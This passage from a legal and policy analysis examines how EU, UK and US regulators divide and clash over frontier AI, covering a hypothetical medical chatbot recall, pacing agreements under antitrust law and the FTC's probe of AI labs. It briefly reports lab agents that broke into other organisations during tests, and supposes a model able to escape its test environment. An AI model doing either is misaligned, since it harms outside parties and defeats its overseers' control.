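The word "exclusive" applies only to duties under the AI Act. Privacy authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights keep their own powers, including any power to demand information directly from a company. Under the Omnibus, they now go through the market surveillance authority for documents that the AI Act requires for certain high-risk systems, and that authority must respond without undue delay.

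### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A general-purpose model therefore doesn't qualify merely because it can answer questions about chest pain. If medical device software informs medical decisions about a patient, it generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale and applies stricter checks when a wrong answer could do more harm.

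The company that builds the chatbot is normally the manufacturer, even if it only adds instructions and medical data to a lab's model. It must show that the product is safe and works, although it can't see inside the model. It also needs to know when the lab changes the model, because an update that improves coding could make the model worse at recognising a stroke. The evidence that the notified body accepted would then describe an earlier version of the product.

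The AI Act will add requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices, but the Omnibus postponed these until August 2028. Until then, a national authority that recalls a medical chatbot will mainly use medical-device law. Even after that, companies will report injuries under medical-device law and use the AI Act's incident procedure only for breaches of fundamental rights.

Legislators also tried to reduce duplication. The Commission may exempt products from particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection. For machinery, the Omnibus went further and moved nearly all the requirements into the machinery law. The Commission had proposed the same for medical devices in December 2025, but the Omnibus left those devices under both laws.

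A lab can influence who regulates its product through the purpose it states for it. The medical-device authority is responsible if a lab sells its own chatbot for diagnosis, but the AI Office is responsible if the lab sells much the same chatbot as a general wellness assistant. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment, and at first did not offer it in the EU or Britain. Such a disclaimer doesn't always keep a product from being regulated as a medical device, because authorities also look at how the company advertises it.

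### One chatbot and four authorities

Suppose an American lab with its European headquarters in Dublin sells access to a model. The AI Office tests the model for hacking and weapons risks and closes its examination without ordering changes. A Dutch company uses the model to build a chatbot that tells patients in several countries whether they need a doctor, and a notified body approves the chatbot.

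The chatbot then tells several people with symptoms of a heart attack to rest at home, so the Dutch health inspectorate recalls it. Meanwhile, the Dutch privacy authority finds that the company has no legal basis for sharing patients' conversations with the lab, and suspends the sharing. The lab has been training its next model on those conversations. Because the lab's main European establishment is in Ireland, the Irish privacy authority takes up the part of the case about training.

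| Decision | Whom it binds | Whom the authority must consult or notify | Where to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office orders no changes to the model | Nobody | A board of national representatives, before the evaluation | Nothing to appeal; the lab could challenge an order in the EU's General Court |
| Dutch inspectorate recalls the chatbot | The Dutch company and its distributors | The Commission and other member states | Dutch courts |
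| Dutch privacy authority suspends the data processing | The Dutch company | Privacy authorities in the other countries affected, though it can act first in an emergency | Dutch courts |
| Irish privacy authority bans training on the conversations | The lab | Privacy authorities in the other countries affected | Irish courts |

The Dutch company can't use the AI Office's result to resist the recall. The Office examined whether the model could help someone attack a power station, and under the AI Act its findings don't certify medical safety. The recall doesn't bind the lab, so it can keep selling the model to everyone else. But if the fault lies in the model, the same bad advice may appear in other companies' products, so the inspectorate would be wise to tell the AI Office.

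The company must satisfy both Dutch authorities before it can put the chatbot back on sale. The recall remains until the company fixes the advice about heart attacks. The chatbot also can't run until the company fixes the data processing, because the suspension prevents it from sending conversations to the lab.

If the Commission or another member state objects to the Dutch recall within two months, the Commission reviews the recall. If it finds the recall unjustified, the Dutch inspectorate must withdraw it. The Commission has no such power over the Dutch privacy suspension, because EU law protects the independence of privacy authorities. If privacy authorities in different countries disagree about a case, the EDPB settles the dispute.

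The lab can challenge the Irish order, which is addressed to it, but it would probably struggle to challenge the recall, because its loss comes only through its contract with the Dutch company. It could instead help the company appeal, or wait and argue about the model if the AI Office reopened its examination. Judges in either country can ask the Court of Justice to interpret EU law, but this often takes more than a year.

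Authorities have a weaker duty to consult regulators of other subjects than to consult their counterparts in other countries. The AI Act requires market surveillance and privacy authorities to cooperate on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so it might cover this chatbot, but it omits many other medical devices. Judges have developed a broader duty of cooperation in competition cases. Without that duty, the Dutch inspectorate and the privacy authority could each issue orders without telling the other.

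If the lab had built the chatbot itself, the inspectorate would still have been responsible for the recall, because medical devices are an exception to the AI Office's exclusive power. The lab would then have had to comply with every order and could have appealed each one.

### Britain's privacy regulator

In Britain, the AI safety body's findings have no legal force, so they can't conflict with another authority's order. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces privacy law, can fine a company or order it to stop using data. This makes it one of the few British authorities with binding powers that might apply to a lab's internal testing.

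The ICO has used its powers cautiously. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations during tests, the ICO said on 3 August 2026 that it was "monitoring developments closely" and was in regular contact with both labs, according to CNA's *UK regulator says it is monitoring developments after rogue AI agent hacks*. LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents* reports that the ICO had not announced a formal investigation. The ICO would need evidence that the incidents involved personal data covered by British law, and the labs' public accounts may not have settled whether they did.

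The ICO has had more success with ordinary data practices. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October, ten leading AI developers had changed their practices or promised to, after the ICO called for evidence. The ICO then turned to AI agents, and its official Richard Nevinson warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The labs cooperated with a regulator that could have fined them, though nobody outside knows what they left out.

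If the medical chatbot went on sale in Britain, the medicines regulator could recall it and the ICO could stop the data processing. The company could appeal against the ICO's order to a specialist tribunal. Neither regulator would have to consult UK AISI, even if the institute had tested the model and knew why it gave bad advice. The joint advisory service that British regulators have piloted doesn't include the medicines regulator or the institute. This avoids a formal conflict between the regulators and the institute, but the regulators could easily act without learning what the institute knows.

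This might change if the government gave UK AISI, or a new regulator, the power to release or block models. The law would need to state whether approval protects a lab from action by the ICO. In the EU, approval does not protect a lab from action by data-protection authorities.

### Whether the overlap is worth it

The main argument for overlapping authorities is that they catch one another's mistakes. Suppose three authorities each have a 60% chance of noticing that a product is dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is

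1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

Separate authorities are also harder for a lab to win over. Unlike a voluntary testing body, a medicines regulator doesn't need the lab's goodwill. Its staff also know things that AI specialists don't, such as how frightened patients describe chest pain.

But the same arithmetic applies to unnecessary bans. If each authority has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe product, the chance that at least one does so is

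1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Keeping a safe medical chatbot off the market could also lead to deaths, especially where doctors are scarce. The 93.6% figure overstates the benefit because the authorities don't all look for the same faults. A privacy authority, for example, is unlikely to notice a wrong dose. All three authorities may also rely on the same documents from the lab.

Contradictory remedies are a more serious problem than contradictory verdicts. A company that faces a recall and a suspension can obey both by stopping, but it can't obey both authorities if one orders it to keep logs and the other orders it to delete them. Fixing a problem for one authority can also create a problem for another. If the lab retrains its model without the patients' forum posts, the new model may give worse medical advice, so the notified body has to check the chatbot again. If the chatbot company then collects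 more conversations to correct the advice, it may need to satisfy the privacy authority again.

If a fix for one authority has a chance *f* of requiring another examination, and each examination takes *t* months, the examinations take *t*/(1 − *f*) months in total on average, assuming *f* stays the same each time. With three-month examinations and a 50% chance of another one, a company waits six months on average, but some companies wait much longer.

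Putting every decision in one agency would remove these conflicts, but it would remove the independent checks too. A narrower rule could avoid most of the conflicts while keeping those checks. Any authority could order a company to stop without asking the others, since delay might hurt people. Before ordering it to delete, retrain or keep something, the authority would have to ask the others whether the order would destroy evidence or make the product less safe. They would have a few days to answer. If the authorities still disagreed, the company would preserve the data or model, with access restricted, until a court decided.

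## Conflicts with competition authorities

Competition authorities are more likely to object to how an AI safety body responds to a danger, whereas privacy and product-safety authorities may disagree with it about whether a product is dangerous. Delaying a launch or limiting who gets a model can protect the public, but it can also protect some companies from their rivals.

### Release gates and smaller developers

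In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the US government should have the legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) correctly predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to letting established drug companies design an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

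The critics' best argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers. Suppose getting a model through a release gate costs any developer £20 million in staff, secure computers and lawyers. A lab that earns £10 billion a year would spend 0.2% of its revenue, while a start-up that earns £100 million would spend 20%. A delay would also hurt the start-up more, because it may have nothing else to sell while it waits.

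Drug approval offers some evidence that this happens. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that American approval rules sharply reduced research productivity at smaller drug companies, while the largest companies gained more from weaker competition than they lost. An approval requirement for AI might do less damage, since the cost of training a frontier model already keeps most companies out. It would probably be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model after release and may earn little from it.

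Legislators could exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 does for most of its duties. Lawfare notes that Amodei wants rules to spare companies that aren't working at the frontier. But an exemption stops protecting a start-up once it is big enough to threaten the leading labs. It would be helped for longer if the government paid for testing through a levy on revenue.

### Early access for trusted partners

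Under the June 2026 executive order, a lab and the government can choose "trusted partners" to receive a powerful model before everyone else. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, point out that the order doesn't define who qualifies. They think a delay that affects every customer equally has little effect on competition, but giving one company access before its rival could matter a great deal. If two security firms compete to protect hospitals, for example, the one with the new model could find flaws that its rival can't and take the rival's customers.

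Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, cites an April 2026 analysis that Glasswing could break US antitrust (competition) law. However, US companies can generally choose their customers. The case against Glasswing would be much stronger if Anthropic had agreed with some members to keep their competitors out.

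Antitrust law is little help when officials choose which companies get early access to a model, because it doesn't apply to the federal government. Hayes and colleagues report a fear that officials could use this choice to punish companies that have fallen out of favour. The Commerce Department's June list of organisations cleared to use Mythos 5 was secret, so a company left off it could not tell whether a competitor was on it. Published criteria and a fixed end date for early access would reduce the problem without giving attackers the model sooner.

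### Agreements to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay called for labs to coordinate their pace. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that this could mean shared checkpoints. For instance, a developer whose model could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before going further. Labs might also limit the computing power they use for training. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions".

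OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. He did not think they needed a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

Within days, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies began coordinating in July and illegally agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions less valuable (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs will need to show that those statements reflect an agreement, since several companies can call for the same thing independently.

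The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements between rivals as illegal "per se", whatever the reason for them, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, shows that the risk depends on how labs design a pause. A separate analysis, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, covers the sharing of safety information. Their conclusions are roughly these:

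| What the labs do | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of an attack or a vulnerability | Low, if they leave out prices, plans and launch dates |
| Decide separately to slow down | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Sign separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings can pause them all | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a joint agreement |
| Sign an agreement to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
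| Obey a law that orders them to pause | Low |

Felstead notes that labs would trust a pause only if it came with firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, and that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Courts might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more favourable to labs. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. The argument is economically plausible,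 but relying on it would be risky for a lab because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

The EU treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting production or technical development. The ban covers "concerted practices", in which rivals coordinate without a formal agreement. A senior Commission official stressed this in March 2026 when discussing pricing algorithms, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The ban would also apply to labs that privately told one another their planned launch dates.

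The closest European precedent is a 2021 case in which the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Labs could similarly develop a common test for models' hacking ability, but they could not agree that nobody would build safeguards better than the test required.

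European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition. A short pause to fix a danger might qualify, but labs would have to show that the danger was real and that milder measures would not have been enough.

### Exemptions, orders and guidance

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but officials don't seem keen. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

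Labs have some existing options, though none fits well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, but this generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pause would. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a permanent part of that law, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between rivals to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to organise supplies of medical equipment for the pandemic. To use it for a pause, they would have to conclude that slowing AI served national defence, and President Trump has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax.

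Informal encouragement from government does not protect labs from competition law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this did not give them immunity. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The president's approval may not protect an agreement between them on launch dates. European law is similar, and excuses companies only if the state left them no choice.

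Antitrust risk is an argument for giving a safety body authority over deployment. If CAISI asks every lab to wait three weeks and each says it will wait if the others do, the labs may have made an agreement under antitrust law. If a statute let CAISI order the delay, the labs would be obeying the law. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court barred an antitrust claim against investment banks because it clashed with the work of an active securities regulator. Labs might get the same protection from an active AI regulator, but they are unlikely to get it from a body that can only make requests.

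No American authority appears to have published guidance on coordinated AI pauses. The closest is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between rivals in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that officials were considering updating the cyber guidance and that no lab had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

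Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested that the Justice Department use business review letters, in which it tells a company whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A letter would reassure labs, but it would not bind state attorneys general or the subscribers who are already suing. The department's December guidance is about corporate compliance with existing law, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

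### When one authority applies another's law

An authority may need to interpret a law that another authority enforces. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook (now Meta) to stop requiring users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from other apps and websites. The Bundeskartellamt considered this requirement an abuse of a dominant position, partly because it broke the GDPR. Meta replied that only privacy authorities could decide what the GDPR required.

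In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may find a breach of privacy law if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. But it must cooperate with the privacy authorities:

1. It checks whether a privacy authority or the court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. It can't contradict such a ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
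2. If it is unsure what the ruling covers, if a privacy authority is still investigating, or if it suspects a breach that nobody has examined, it must consult the privacy authority.
3. The privacy authority must answer within a reasonable time, and the competition authority may have to wait for its decision.
4. If the privacy authority doesn't answer or has no objection, the competition authority can continue.

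Suppose a dominant lab refuses to let a rival build on its best model and says that the AI Act's safety duties require the refusal. The Bundeskartellamt might need to decide whether they do. By analogy with *Meta*, it should check whether the AI Office has ruled on the restriction and consult the Office if it hasn't. If the Office had ordered the restriction, the Bundeskartellamt could not treat the order as a mistake, but it could examine whether the lab had applied it more harshly to rivals than to its own products.

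No court has applied *Meta* to the AI Act. The ruling probably does apply, because the judges based it on a general duty of cooperation in the EU treaty. It is less clear whether the ruling also lets the AI Office consider competition when choosing between two ways to make a model safe. It is also unclear whether a competition authority must respect the Office's decision to close an examination without an order. A "reasonable time" for a privacy case could be longer than the interval between two model launches.

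### Punishing the same conduct twice

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice explained how this applies to companies in two judgments in March 2022.

In *bpost*, the Belgian postal regulator had fined the national postal company €2.3 million for a discount scheme that discriminated between customers. A court later annulled that decision. The Belgian competition authority had meanwhile fined the company €37.4 million for abusing its dominance with the same scheme. The Court of Justice held that two authorities can punish the same facts under different laws if:

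- the laws pursue different, complementary aims
- companies can predict from clear rules that both laws may apply and that the authorities will coordinate
- the authorities do coordinate, and act close together in time
- the total punishment is no harsher than the conduct deserves.

In *Nordzucker*, competition authorities in Germany and Austria had both pursued a sugar cartel under the ban on cartels, so they had the same aim. The court held that Austria could punish the cartel only for effects that the German decision had not covered.

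AI labs could face similar problems if several of them learned of the same dangerous fault and secretly agreed not to report it. The AI Office could fine them for failing to report, and the Commission's competition department could fine them for the agreement. The fines would serve different aims, so both would probably be lawful under *bpost* if the total were proportionate. For a lab with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million under the AI Act and €1 billion under competition law. If the AI Office and a national authority each fined a company for the same breach of the AI Act, the second fine would be much harder to defend under *Nordzucker*.

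Article 99 of the AI Act requires national authorities to consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same act. Article 101, which governs the AI Office's fines on labs, has no such requirement. The court hasn't decided whether the Commission can meet the coordination requirement when two of its own departments are involved.

The rule covers punishment, so it probably wouldn't apply to a recall or delay meant to protect the public. A decision to take no action would block later punishment only if the authority had properly examined the merits. American fines don't trigger the rule. The US constitutional ban on double jeopardy generally doesn't stop separate agencies from imposing civil penalties for the same conduct.

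### How authorities can coordinate

Lawmakers can put one authority in charge of each case, as the GDPR does with its lead authority and the AI Act does with the AI Office. British competition law is more flexible, in that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) shares its powers with sector regulators such as Ofcom, and they agree on who will take each case. Having one authority lead prevents duplicate investigations, but that authority may give less weight to another authority's concerns.

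A duty to consult leaves each authority in charge of its own law. It works best with a deadline and a rule for what happens if the consulted authority doesn't reply, as in *Meta*, because otherwise one authority can delay another indefinitely.

Lawmakers can also limit how authorities reuse information. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use what the banks had told the Commission in a competition investigation as evidence. But the court did not expect officials to suffer "acute amnesia", and let them rely on the information to open their own investigation. An information firewall around a testing body would therefore need to forbid tips as well as the use of documents as evidence.

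Article 74 of the AI Act requires national market surveillance authorities to report each year to competition authorities anything they find that might matter for competition law. Product plans that a company explains to a safety inspector could therefore reach a competition investigator.

Britain relies on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has no legal powers and can't settle a dispute or give a company a binding answer. The CMA, Ofcom and the ICO (the privacy regulator) set it up in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. The members plan work together and share research, and they ran the pilot advisory service on AI.

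Cooperation of this kind can still help. When Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser, the ICO had reason to welcome better privacy, while the CMA feared that Google's advertising business would gain an unfair advantage. The CMA consulted the ICO and in 2022 accepted binding promises from Google about how it would make the change. The two regulators had years to work on this, whereas a disagreement about an AI launch might have to be settled in days. UK AISI also isn't a member of the forum.

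### The FTC's investigation of AI labs

The FTC enforces competition law and also protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could investigate the labs without a new AI law. It opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September. In *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, Keith (2026) notes that this inquiry is about danger to consumers, unlike the agency's 2024 study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

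In October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to seek testimony from top executives. CAISI has no power to demand such documents or testimony.

The FTC can act against a lab that misled customers about safety, or whose product caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid. It usually acts after something has gone wrong, and it has no general right to test a model before launch. For a first offence it can often obtain only an order, with fines if the company later breaks it. As of early October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

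An FTC investigation could still affect what labs tell a testing body. Suppose CAISI finds that a lab's model can escape from its test environment, and the lab then advertises the model as secure. CAISI's report would be strong evidence that the advertising was deceptive. A firewall between the agencies could stop CAISI from handing over the report, but the FTC could demand the lab's own copy.

Outside evaluators may face the same demands. Engadget reports that the FTC plans to send demands to other AI companies later. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) claims that the recipients will include METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and attributes this to CBS News. CBS's initial story doesn't mention METR, so the claim is unconfirmed.

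How much this should worry a lab depends on what the FTC could learn anyway. Let *a* be the chance that the FTC discovers a problem if the lab tells nobody, *c* the chance if the lab tells the testing body, *F* the cost of discovery and *H* the value of the testers' help. A lab that considers only its own interest shares the problem when

*H* > (*c* − *a*)*F*.

Suppose a lab would lose £100 million if a problem were discovered. If sharing information about the problem raises the chance of discovery from 40% to 50%, sharing costs the lab £10 million on average. For a lab that kept the problem out of its records, sharing might raise the chance from 5% to 45%, which would cost it £40 million. The labs with the worst records would therefore have the most reason to keep quiet. A duty to keep good records would weaken that incentive, and so would credit for honesty. Under the Justice Department's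 December guidance, self-reporting can count in a company's favour, but the guidance doesn't bind the FTC.

There is no public evidence yet that labs have become less open because of the FTC's investigation. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without its usual safeguards, months after the investigation began. But the FTC can't easily demand files from UK AISI, a foreign body, so labs' dealings with CAISI would be a better test. Neither CAISI nor the labs publish enough about those dealings for outsiders to see a change.
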